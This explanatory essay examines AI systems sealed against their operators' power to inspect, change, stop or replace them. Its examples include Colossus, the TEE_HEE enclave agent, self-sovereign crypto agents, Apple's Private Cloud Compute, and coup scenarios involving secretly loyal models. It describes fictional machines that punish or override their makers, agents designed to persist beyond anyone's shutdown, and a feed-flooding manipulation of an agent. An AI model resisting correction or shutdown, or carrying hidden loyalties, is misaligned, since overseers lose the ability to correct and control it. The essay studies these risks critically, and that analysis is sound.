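# Sealed AI systems without operator override: the reasons for them and the costs

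## What it means to seal an AI system against its operators

A sealed AI system is one whose operators have given up some of their power over it. They may be unable to look inside it, change it, or switch it off. Engineers normally want to keep these powers, because the ability to stop and repair a machine is the last protection against faults that nobody foresaw. Some designers have nevertheless proposed sealing systems on purpose, and a few have built them. They argue that sealing a system prevents anyone from misusing it or breaking it by accident. Sealing also prevents anyone from correcting the system.

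### The Colossus story

The fullest picture of such a machine comes from fiction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's 1970 film of it, an American government hands its nuclear arsenal to a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains. The film's Colossus has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Frame Rated's film review *COLOSSUS* describes how the chief designer, Charles Forbin, switches the machine on with a hand-held device and then permanently closes a bomb-proof hatch behind him. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's own summary of the design, that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running, and that includes Forbin.

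The film's President explains the decision to the world by saying that everyone makes mistakes, and that with nuclear weapons mankind can no longer risk one. The machine, he says, feels no fear or hatred, cannot act in a fit of temper, and cannot act at all while there is no threat. The mountain protects it from enemy missiles and also from Americans who might tamper with it. In the novel, Forbin has doubts about this, while the President is glad to be rid of the burden.

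In its first message, Colossus reports a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, which American intelligence had missed, and asks for a line to it. Both governments agree. The two computers soon exchange messages in a language no human can follow, so the leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the line. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the leaders restore the line too late to save a Soviet oil field and the town beside it.

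The scientists then try their remaining options. They cannot get into the mountain, but crews still service the missiles, so the two governments plan to swap the detonators for fakes. The programmers can still feed programs into the machine, so they try to overload it with a doctored test program. Both attempts fail, and Colossus has the programmers responsible executed. It later detonates two warheads, one in each country, as a lesson against interference.

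The story illustrates what a seal takes away, though it isn't evidence of how a real AI would behave, because Jones was writing a thriller and needed the machine to turn on its builders. Forbin's side could still cut a cable, service a warhead or type a message, but only from outside the machine, and the machine could use its weapons to punish anyone who did so. When the hatch closed, the builders lost every way of acting on Colossus itself, before they had learned anything about how it would behave.

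### Operators, access and override

An operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and would normally have administrative control of it. Operators usually have two kinds of access. Physical access is the ability to reach the machine, its power supply and its parts. Administrative access is the ability to log in, change software or settings, and issue commands with an operator's authority. On a home computer, one person has both. In a large data centre, they often belong to different people. A technician can unplug a cable without knowing any password, and the engineer who knows the password may never have been in the building.

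It can be hard to say who operates an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and not just answer questions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of an analyst agent that relies on one company's language model, adjustments to that model supplied by the enterprise using it, tools from independent makers, and a second agent that fetches documents. Each supplier influences what the agent does, so an enterprise that locks itself out of the agent's memory has not fully sealed the agent if someone else can still update or withdraw the underlying model.

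An override is an operator's power to stop a system or change its course. The European Union's AI Act treats these as separate abilities. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system itself through a "stop" button or something similar. The Act thus uses "override" more narrowly, for setting aside a result. The wider sense is more useful here because a seal can remove either ability and leave the other. A shutdown capability, popularly called a "kill switch", is a tested technical means of stopping a system. An override needs that or some other working means, and a person with the authority to use it.

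### Five powers that come apart

"Control" is too coarse a word for what operators give up. They ordinarily hold five powers:

- to inspect the system, which means reading its memory, code and records and not only its output;
- to instruct it, by giving it tasks or orders that it will carry out;
- to modify it, by changing its code, its settings or, in a system that learned from data, the numerical weights that produce its behaviour;
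- to stop it, by a command or by cutting the power;
- to replace it, by putting another system in its role, with whatever keys, accounts or equipment the old one controlled.

A system is sealed if its operators have given up one or more of these powers, so calling a system sealed means little without specifying which ones. Four cases show how much sealed systems can differ in the powers their operators keep.

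| System | Inspect | Instruct | Modify | Stop | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, closed in every way | No | It receives messages but need not obey | No | No | No |
| A data centre that nobody can enter but engineers administer remotely | Yes | Yes | Software only | Yes, by remote command | Software only |
| A software agent that nobody can log in to, on a machine whose plug is within reach | No | Only through the inputs its program accepts | No | Yes, by cutting the power | In part: a new agent starts without the old one's keys |
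| An isolated laboratory model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows have real examples. Microsoft's Project Natick ran servers in a closed vessel on the sea floor, and the TEE_HEE agent's builders locked themselves out of its social-media account.

Sealing an AI system can remove its operator's power to replace it, which is the power people most easily overlook. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about what becomes of software agents when their owners die, describes agents that earn money into their own wallets. Such an agent generates its cryptographic keys inside protected hardware, and afterwards no one, including the person who deployed it, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. If that person owns the computer, he can still shut the agent down, but he cannot start a successor that spends the old agent's money or honours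 its promises.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record of which thousands of independent computers keep copies. Its developers cannot recall it once they have deployed it, but they can publish a better one and ask users to move. The old contract keeps running alongside the new one, with fewer users if people do move.

The powers are distinct, but some depend on others. Anyone who can rewrite a program can normally make it halt, so an operator who really means to give up the power to stop a system must also give up the power to modify it. An operator who can stop a system but not inspect it has to decide when to stop it from its outward behaviour alone, which is a poor guide if the fault does not show. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, makes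 a similar division when it names observing a system's state and changing that state as the key points in controlling it. Inspection is a form of observing, and the other four powers are ways of changing the system's state.

### What sealing is easily confused with

A seal keeps people from reaching an AI, while containment keeps the AI from reaching the outside world. Researchers who run a model on a computer with no network connection have contained it, but they can still open it up, alter it or delete it. The builders of Colossus sealed it instead. They put up barriers only against people, and gave the machine missiles and sensors all over the world. Sealing and containment are easy to confuse because both call for thick walls and locked doors. They differ in who can open the doors and what the machine can do while they are shut.

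Ordinary computer security can also look like sealing. A company that runs an agent on rented cloud machines may not trust the cloud provider, or may fear that an intruder has taken over the provider's systems. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* aims to keep an agent's computations confidential and unaltered even then. This protection often relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. But the paper also requires that someone supervise the agent's actions and be able to trace them to their source. The provider is locked out while the company stays in charge. A designer who wanted a sealed system could start from the same hardware and lock out the company as well.

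Autonomy is also distinct from being sealed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts without ongoing human participation. The definition leaves open whether someone with the password could still get into the system. ISO/IEC likewise treats the degree of external control, from none to direct control, as something that can vary in systems at various levels of automation.

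In practice, the line between sealed and unsealed systems is less clear than the definitions suggest, because operators can lose the power to stop an agent that nobody sealed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that copies itself across rented machines and treats each one as disposable. Its operator might hold every password, but shutting down a machine would remove only one of many copies.

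Operators keep most of the control that matters over a remote machine as long as it accepts their commands. They cannot replace a failed part, but engineers have repaired the software of spacecraft that no one will ever touch again.

### How long a seal lasts

Some seals hold only while a program runs. If a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects an agent's memory on a single computer, the computer's owner cannot read that memory but can still stop the agent by turning the computer off. The seal limits what the owner can learn and change, but it does not ensure that the agent keeps running.

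Other seals have no natural end. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says of smart contracts that "they cannot be recalled, not even by their authors", because no single computer runs them. This is slightly overstated, since many authors include a way to pause or upgrade a contract before they publish it. A contract without either lasts as long as anyone keeps the blockchain running.

The paper's agents combine the two arrangements by holding sealed keys and paying for their own computing and storage out of their earnings. An agent that runs out of money stops running, but anyone can restart it by sending it a small sum, with or without its former owner's approval. How long a seal lasts therefore depends less on the strength of the lock than on how many places the program runs in and who supplies its power. Colossus had its own reactor, so it didn't need an outside supplier.

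### Corrigibility and the safe state

Sealing restricts access to a system, whereas corrigibility concerns the system's own behaviour. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not work against them. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of very capable AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced a report by Nate Soares and three co-authors, calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Soares and his co-authors thought corrigibility had to be designed in, because a rational agent has a default incentive to resist being switched off or given a new goal, since its current goal would then probably go unmet. According to *Human Control* (2023), they also wanted the system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it while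 it rewrites itself or builds new subsystems, but no algorithm so far met all their criteria. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) widens the idea to include keeping developers and users informed. It acknowledges that this may one day conflict with letting agents work alone, since an agent that keeps people in control has to keep checking in with them. A system can be corrigible, sealed, both or neither. Even a fully corrigible system cannot be corrected if a perfect seal keeps everyone out, while an incorrigible system on an ordinary computer may be easy to switch off, provided that it has found no way to prevent this. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a study of AI systems that learn what a human wants while assisting them, therefore argues for a shutdown button that works even when every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the system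 listens.

Stopping a system helps only if it has a safe state, meaning a condition in which people can leave it stopped without causing harm. A train can stop safely almost anywhere along the line, but an airliner at cruising height has to land first. A trading agent that loses power halfway through a series of deals leaves the rest of them open, and if it alone held the keys, nobody can close them. Article 14 therefore asks for a stop that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses corrigibility for cases where safe shutdown procedures already exist and are ready to run, so people still have to prepare them. Colossus would have been hard to stop safely even with an off switch, because turning it off would have left one country without its defence while Guardian was still running.

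### The reasons designers give

Designers offer four reasons for sealing a system against its operators. The first is to prevent abuse, since operators who cannot reach a system cannot turn it against the people who depend on it. The second is to make a commitment credible, as when a government wants an enemy to believe that nobody can call off its retaliation. Third, sealing may prove to outsiders that a program is acting by itself and not under a person's control. Fourth, it may prevent human mistakes by keeping people from intervening, which is the reason the President gave when he announced Colossus.

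## How hardware can lock out its own administrators

The builders of Colossus sealed it inside a mountain to keep people out. Today a designer can get some of the same effect with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature of ordinary server processors that Intel, AMD and ARM all offer. A few groups have used TEEs to lock themselves out of their own systems, mainly to prove to strangers that no person controls a running program.

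### Inside a trusted execution environment

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read everything, including the passwords and keys that running programs keep in memory. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can copy them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this because the processor encrypts the protected memory, often called an enclave, with a key that stays in the chip. An enclave can hold a single program or, as with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a whole virtual machine, meaning an operating system and everything that runs on it.

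Secrecy alone isn't enough, because an administrator could load a doctored program into the enclave at the start. The processor therefore also measures what it loads. It computes a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint: if anyone changes one character of the program, the hash comes out completely different. In TDX, one hash covers the initial image of the virtual machine, and four registers record what happens as it starts up. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a guide from a company that sells TEE-based cloud computing, explains how the fourth register works. It stores a running hash, which the processor updates with every new entry:

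new value = hash(old value followed by new entry)

Nobody can remove an entry from such a value. An outsider with the full list of entries can replay them in order and check whether they produce the same string.

Once the program is running, it can generate a pair of cryptographic keys, share the public key, and keep the private key in the enclave.

Remote attestation lets a stranger confirm all this from a distance. The processor issues a signed certificate, called a quote, that contains the hashes, the state of the machine's firmware and a field that the program fills in, typically with its public key. The stranger checks the signature through a chain of certificates back to the published key of the manufacturer, Intel, then builds the program from its public source code and compares its hash with the one in the quote. If everything matches, a genuine chip was running that program, and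 any message signed with the matching private key came from it.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is any good. If the published code has a back door, the hashes will still match, so someone competent has to read the code.

A TEE has little protection against physical tampering. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in a sturdier device, the hardware security module. Its makers can wrap the electronics in a battery-powered mesh of fine wires, and if someone drills through the mesh or opens the case, a circuit erases the keys. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for these devices, requires such a response at its higher levels. If a sealed agent ran in a module like this, an operator who broke in would stop the agent but would also destroy the only key to any money it held.

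### TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE, a chatbot with its own account on X (formerly Twitter) and a cryptocurrency wallet, went live on 29 October 2024. Staff of Nous Research, an AI company, built it with members of Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain software. The wallet was the easy part. According to Nous Research, the program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. The X account took more work, because X gives people who lose a password several ways back in. The program took the account over in steps:

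1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account. It checked that this account had no recovery options and then replaced the password with one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X through a browser inside the enclave, set a new password there too, and made the email account the contact address.
3. It deleted any phone number and connected app, and ended all open sessions, so that no developer could stay logged in on an old device.
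4. It obtained an access token that let it read and post without the browser. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

Right after the password change, the processor issued a quote containing the account's name. Since the published program could only reach that point after taking over the account, the quote was evidence that nobody else still had the password. The virtual machine had no login for root (the account with unlimited rights over a machine) and no SSH server (the usual way to type commands into a remote machine). An administrator could stop the machine but not look inside or steer it.

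The makers disclosed what they had left unlocked. The agent ran on a single machine, so they could shut it down. Its language model ran elsewhere. The program sent its questions to OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to various models, and Nous Research had to trust that service to return what the model produced. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials in a log, so that a person could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. The proof of independence therefore held for only a week, because after that a person could write the posts again and the old quote would look the same.

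The language model is the most serious of these gaps. The enclave protected the account, the agent's memory and the loop that decided when to post, but the model ran outside it, so whoever controlled the model's answers could have written the posts. The company that runs X could also suspend the account or post from it, regardless of the enclave.

The quote was also hard to check. Phala admits that outsiders could not yet rebuild the base system bit for bit from its source. The makers couldn't publish the file with the agent's launch settings because it contained access keys for paid services. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement about a file is true without showing the file. The proof covered the file's hash and the line that named the program, so the other settings stayed hidden. In the quote that Phala printed, two of the three registers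 meant for the startup files still hold only zeros, apparently their starting value, and Phala does not explain why. None of this suggests foul play, but a follower who wanted to be sure had to do a lot of work and still take some things on trust.

About an hour and a half after the launch, a stranger issued a cryptocurrency token named after the agent, which reached a valuation of $45 million, according to Phala. Phala argues that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the agent has no link to the token. The data can support that claim about the agent's code, but they can't show which tokens the agent's makers bought, because the makers were outside the enclave.

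### A promise that nobody can check

Nous Research built TEE_HEE as a critique of Truth Terminal, a chatbot by Andy Ayrey that had become famous on X earlier in 2024. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) recount in *Trustless Autonomy* that Truth Terminal obtained 50,000 dollars in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a token its fans launched reached a peak valuation of a billion dollars. But Truth Terminal's developer held its passwords, and Nous Research points out that a person had to paste its replies into X by hand. Followers couldn't tell whether that person was passing them on faithfully. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

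The developer could promise not to interfere, but even an honest developer could not prove that he was keeping the promise, because a person cannot choose to forget a password he has seen, and copying one leaves no trace. If an enclave generates the password and never releases it, the developer has nothing to promise, and strangers can check for themselves that he is unable to interfere. On this view, only that inability should convince a third party. Nous Research goes further and calls any agent that cannot prove exclusive ownership of its accounts "just a sophisticated puppet".

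The point about passwords seems essentially right to me, but people will believe in an agent's independence and stake money on it without proof, as they did with Truth Terminal.

 Its force is about what ought to convince people, and there it holds up.

Proving that no person writes the agent's posts requires less sealing than the language of TEE_HEE's developers suggests. Developers must give up the power to instruct or modify the agent, but they can keep the power to stop it, because a stopped agent posts nothing that could deceive anyone. Restarts would have to be visible, since an operator who could quietly restart the agent until it produced something he liked would have some influence over the posts. TEE_HEE fits this reading, since its developers kept the power to shut it down.

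Nous Research also mentions a lighter method, in which the agent would sign each post with a private key from the enclave and followers could ignore any post without a signature. The developers could then keep the account's password and delete harmful posts, but they couldn't pass off their own words as the agent's.

Protecting an agent from interference also doesn't make it independent. The builders choose the model and write the instructions before they close the enclave, and afterwards anyone on the internet can influence the agent through what it reads. A developer told Hu and colleagues about an attack on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and create successors. Attackers flooded an agent's X feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. The enclave did nothing to prevent this, because the messages arrived through the agent's normal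 input.

### Why people build such agents, and what worries them

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed recordings of ten public talks, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain. They found the interviewees by writing to known developers and asking them to suggest others. The study therefore shows what some builders think, but it can't show how common their views are, least of all among the people who give these agents money.

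The main motive was distrust of other people. Investors in cryptocurrency projects often lose money when a founder suddenly sells his holdings. One developer said that people trust an agent because its "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Another said that AIs don't trick people the way humans do, but Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models. Others liked that no single company could alter an agent, that anyone could inspect its payments on a blockchain, or that nobody had to get up at three in the morning to approve a transaction.

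The same people had many worries. One compared a fully on-chain agent to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The creator of a social app said that agents on it publish material that breaks the community's norms and that nobody can delete. A cloud developer said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start up again somewhere else, a problem that mirrors the one TEE_HEE set out to solve. Hu and colleagues note that the builders had not foreseen many of these difficulties before deployment.

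Hu and colleagues draw a dilemma from this. A kill switch inside the enclave leaves a person in charge, which defeats the purpose, and without one nobody can step in when the language model goes wrong. The interviews themselves soften it a little. The developers of Spore.fun built in a switch that works by rule: if the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running that agent. Several interviewees added that most present agents collapse once someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. (Switches that several people share, or that expire, are a further possibility.)

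Builders may also give up control to avoid liability, a less noble motive that doesn't depend on what they think about proof. One developer whose team kept an agent running said the team remained legally responsible for whatever the agent did, because the team controlled whether it ran.

### "Sovereign agents" in 2026

More recent work has moved from proving an agent's independence to making the agent hard to stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "agentic sovereignty" for an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources when nobody can override it because the underlying infrastructure resists intervention. The paper treats this as a matter of degree that depends on how "hard" the infrastructure is. That is sensible, but its examples are less careful. It says that even the deployer of a Spore.fun agent cannot terminate it alone, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu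 and Long, 2026) says that no human can intervene to stop one. Yet a Spore.fun developer described the kill switch in the 2025 interviews. The claims are compatible if the switch runs purely by rule and nobody can press it, but an agent that stops when its token does badly is not unstoppable. Botao Amber Hu also co-wrote all three papers, so they are not independent sources.

*Crypto x AI* draws a useful line here.

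The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to keep running when someone wants to stop it. Giving an agent a wallet increases neither ability. Current agents have a good deal of the first but often little of the second, because an administrator can shut down the server.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* expands the distinction into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by withdrawing its credentials. At Level 2 the agent pays its own costs, so its expected revenue must at least cover model queries, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host, and shutting down that host disables it however much money it has. At Level 3 it can start new copies faster than others take them down, and at Level 4 it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.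 TEE_HEE ran on a single machine, so it was no higher than Level 2. An enclave protects an agent's secrets at any level, but the agent needs money and copies to keep running. According to the paper, no agent was known to have reached Level 4 as of April 2026.

Developers can already put agents into enclaves with little effort. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes a partnership between ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of TEEs. Outsiders have a harder time checking these agents. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for "trustless agents", provides for public registries of agents' identities, their reputations and independent validations of their work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on a main network. Most of the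 registered identities never became active agents, and 53 per cent of the identities on Ethereum lacked even the link that should lead to a description of the agent.

Hu and Long's own speculative design goes furthest. Its AI executor would carry out a dead person's wishes indefinitely, with no custodian able to override it. Volunteers have drafted and rehearsed such wills on a website, but the project activates none of them. The author of a will can still agree in advance to let descendants, a court or a community vote terminate the agent. Hu and Long recall that *The Trial* exists because Max Brod refused Kafka's request to burn his manuscripts. An executor that nobody could influence would have burned them.

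Some people may not want such a clause. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, describes meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe computation can't be unsafe. Nobody can check that report, but it suggests that proof of independence is only one of the motives people have.

### Private Cloud Compute

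Apple uses similar techniques for nearly the opposite purpose. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed it to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from reading what a user sends. The servers have no remote shell, and engineers get no privileged access while the system is running, even to fix an outage. They see only the kinds of log entries and statistics that Apple defined beforehand.

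Apple can still replace the software, but only in public. It records the hash of every production release in a log that it can't delete from without being noticed, and it publishes the software for researchers to examine. A user's phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. If Apple released a version that copied requests, phones would accept it, but the evidence would be public.

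Apple thus gives up the power to inspect users' requests but keeps the powers to modify, stop and replace the system. It needs to make only a promise about privacy believable, so it can give up much less control than the builders of a sovereign agent do. In 2025, Meta announced a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced one for its Private AI Compute service. Processors that run large models, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, now support TEEs too. A successor to TEE_HEE could therefore run an openly available language model inside the protected hardware, which would close the largest gap in the original.

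### Whether the lock holds

All these designs depend on the hardware doing what its maker claims. Calling them "trustless" is misleading, and *Trustless Autonomy* concedes in its definitions that trustlessness often just moves trust to code, hardware or governance. With a TEE, much of that trust moves to the chip maker. Anyone who controlled Intel's signing keys could issue a valid quote for an enclave that didn't exist. Apple's users depend on one company for both the chip and the service, which is partly why the public log matters.

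Academic researchers have published successful physical attacks on TEEs in current server processors, so Phala's claim that not even hackers with physical access to the hardware can tamper with the agent is too strong. The risk may be tolerable for a company that rents space in a guarded data centre, since an attacker first has to get to the machine. It is greater for a sealed agent, because the seal must keep out its operators, who may have the machine in their own building.

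An operator who has given up the power to modify a system also cannot fix flaws found later in the protected software. One of the cloud developers in the 2025 interviews described a compromise in which a single key holder, a group of key holders or a vote on a blockchain can authorise updates to an agent in an enclave. Whoever can authorise a security fix can also authorise other changes, so outsiders judging how independent the agent is have to check who holds those keys.

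## Protecting the system from operators who would abuse it

Anyone who can log in to a powerful AI and change it could turn it against other people. A designer who worries about this may decide that nobody should be able to log in, the designer included. The argument has four steps:

1. Whoever can change a powerful AI can direct its power.
2. Sooner or later, some of the people with that access will be corrupt, or will act under threat, or will hand over to worse successors.
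3. An AI that refuses to serve such people is worthless to them, so they gain nothing by capturing it.
4. Operators should therefore not have the access.

The earlier steps don't fully support the conclusion. An honest operator uses the same access to repair the system, and there may be ways to make an AI refuse a tyrant without locking everyone out.

### Moral hazard and debugging

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, considered the most extreme version of this conflict, a superintelligent machine whose goals would shape the whole human future. He proposed that such a machine should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It should act only where those improved wishes agreed. He chose this goal partly to give the programmers no special say, since in his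 view they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

Yudkowsky reached this view by imagining al-Qaeda members who are programming a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They would refuse to adopt an outsider's values, but an outsider could usefully advise them to distrust their present opinions and take everyone's wishes into account. They would want the outsider to follow the same advice, so Yudkowsky followed it himself.

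Yudkowsky concluded that programmers who adjust the machine once it is running are taking over the world. The programmers therefore give up the power to instruct or modify it, but they may still switch it off: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could also vote on whether to shut it down, or appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to lose even the power to stop the machine eventually, when it starts irrevocably. Before then, someone would have to verify that the machine was better than its programmers at checking whether such a system works.

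Arbital's later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* calls the underlying problem "Moral hazard vs. debugging". The moral hazard is the temptation for programmers to take over the future. The proposal is supposed to keep that temptation small, but it may fail to do so if programmers check the results. Without checking the results, they cannot find their mistakes.

Checking a system's results is hard because a correct result may look like a fault. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to seeing their country in 2000. He thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. With a veto, they might have blocked moral progress while believing they were fixing an error.

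Yudkowsky would limit how much the checkers can choose. A person who can only accept or reject one outcome has one bit of influence over it. He would allow the programmers about three attempts at defining the goal, which he equates to 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and he strongly advises against that. There is no such limit on the influence of someone who can rewrite the goal directly.

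Repeated checking is also a poor way to debug, because it removes only the flaws that checkers can see. Arbital's page warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts to pass, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Letting programmers shut down an AI but not steer it protects people better from corrupt programmers than from honest mistakes. A corrupt programmer cannot use the AI to rule anyone, but an honest one who finds a fault has to start again to correct it. A judge who decides whether to shut the AI down may not be reliable either. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, discusses a version that gives the off switch to an "extrapolated person", an improved model of somebody. A fault in the extrapolation could also give the switch to a bad judge.

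### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) is the hard case for anyone who wants to seal a machine against abuse. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer to do all its work. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, learns from one of them that he must give up his business because people no longer need to look after themselves. The humanoids also intend to take over all driving, which they consider too dangerous for humans. One central brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls all the robots, so smashing a single one would achieve nothing.

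Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have built the humanoids. After his scientific discovery led to a war that ruined his planet, he wanted machines that would protect people and that nobody could exploit, so he made them proof against human interference. No general or politician in the story ever captures them. But Sledge had not foreseen how far they would go to keep people safe, and he could not override them either. After decades as a fugitive, he tries to destroy their central brain from Underhill's garage apartment and fails. The humanoids then operate on his brain, which leaves him content.

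The humanoids never stop following the directive that Sledge wrote, so a defender of sealing can't answer their story, as one can the Colossus story, by saying that we should build a machine that does not turn on its makers. Yudkowsky also mentions the humanoids' story and thinks such an outcome unlikely, since a careless designer would more probably build something that killed everyone than something that smothered them with care. But the more probable fault is also the one people would most need to correct, so his point should not reassure anyone about to seal a machine.

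Williamson's humanoids illustrate how a seal keeps out people who would repair a system as well as people who would abuse it, though a fictional case can't show how often designers make Sledge's mistake. To mend the directive, Sledge would have needed the same access to the central brain that a would-be dictator would have needed to corrupt it. If Sledge had kept a private key, anyone who caught him could have forced him to use it. Designers can reduce that danger by requiring several people to authorise a change together.

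### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes what a bad operator could do with AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The paper estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human brains.

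Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and sometimes these people refuse to obey. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots will in some circumstances carry it out.

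The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose company has automated its research could direct its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually some of these would run military equipment. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that doing this to a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work. If AI does that work, there may be no employees involved who could notice the plan.

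The remaining worry is that a few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and gain abilities in hacking, persuasion and strategy that nobody else could match. They would not need to change the AI's loyalties if it already did whatever an authorised user asked.

These scenarios support the claim that whoever can change a powerful AI can direct its power, but they also show which kinds of access are dangerous. Someone who can modify or instruct a system can use it as an army, which the power to inspect it doesn't allow. Someone who can only stop the system can deprive others of it but can't order it to arrest them. A designer who fears a coup therefore has little reason to give up inspection, but has to weigh the off switch separately because a government could misuse it too.

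Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know how many people would want to seize power. For a long-lasting system, the fear of bad operators doesn't depend on that number being high, because the system will have many operators over time and a single bad one could do great harm. The number does matter for deciding whether abuse is a bigger danger than uncorrected error, since that depends on how likely each is.

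They also think that many who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. This supports the idea that an AI that refuses such people removes their incentive. But an irrevocable seal strengthens the motive to fight over an AI's starting goals, a motive Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating, because whoever writes the goals before the seal closes keeps the advantage for good. Afterwards, an ambitious person could still build an unsealed AI or feed false reports to the sealed one. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool.

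None of their countermeasures seals the system completely. They want developers to write rules against helping with coups and to train AI systems to follow them. They also want independent auditors to check for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. Different teams should control different stages of training, and several people should review the code. Developers should store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places so that later changes to the model can be detected. These controls have to bind even the most senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and spread command over it, so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

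Together, these measures make it harder for one person to change an AI and easier for many people to inspect it. A supporter of sealing could object that a strong leader would simply remove them. Davidson and colleagues admit that this could happen to some of the measures, but point out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. A permanent seal would be harder to remove than any of these measures, but nobody could make an exception to it for a genuine fault.

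A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a person who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the machines, since he can't easily use other people to control them. This makes it easier for a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, to take power for itself. A designer who seals out every operator takes a similar risk, even if his motives are good.

### Refusing an order without resisting shutdown

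Davidson and colleagues propose, among other rules, that AI systems should follow the law. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter develop the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", agents so loyal to their employers that they would commit crimes for them. They want agents, especially in government, to serve their employers only within the law and to refuse illegal orders. They argue that language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so it is no longer necessary to translate particular laws into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined.

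An AI of this kind avoids part of Sledge's problem because a legislature can change what the AI will refuse by changing the law, without anyone modifying the system. But a ruler who controls the legislature can make oppression legal in the same way. Davidson and colleagues add that it is unclear what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is. They also say that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so developers would have to forbid it separately.

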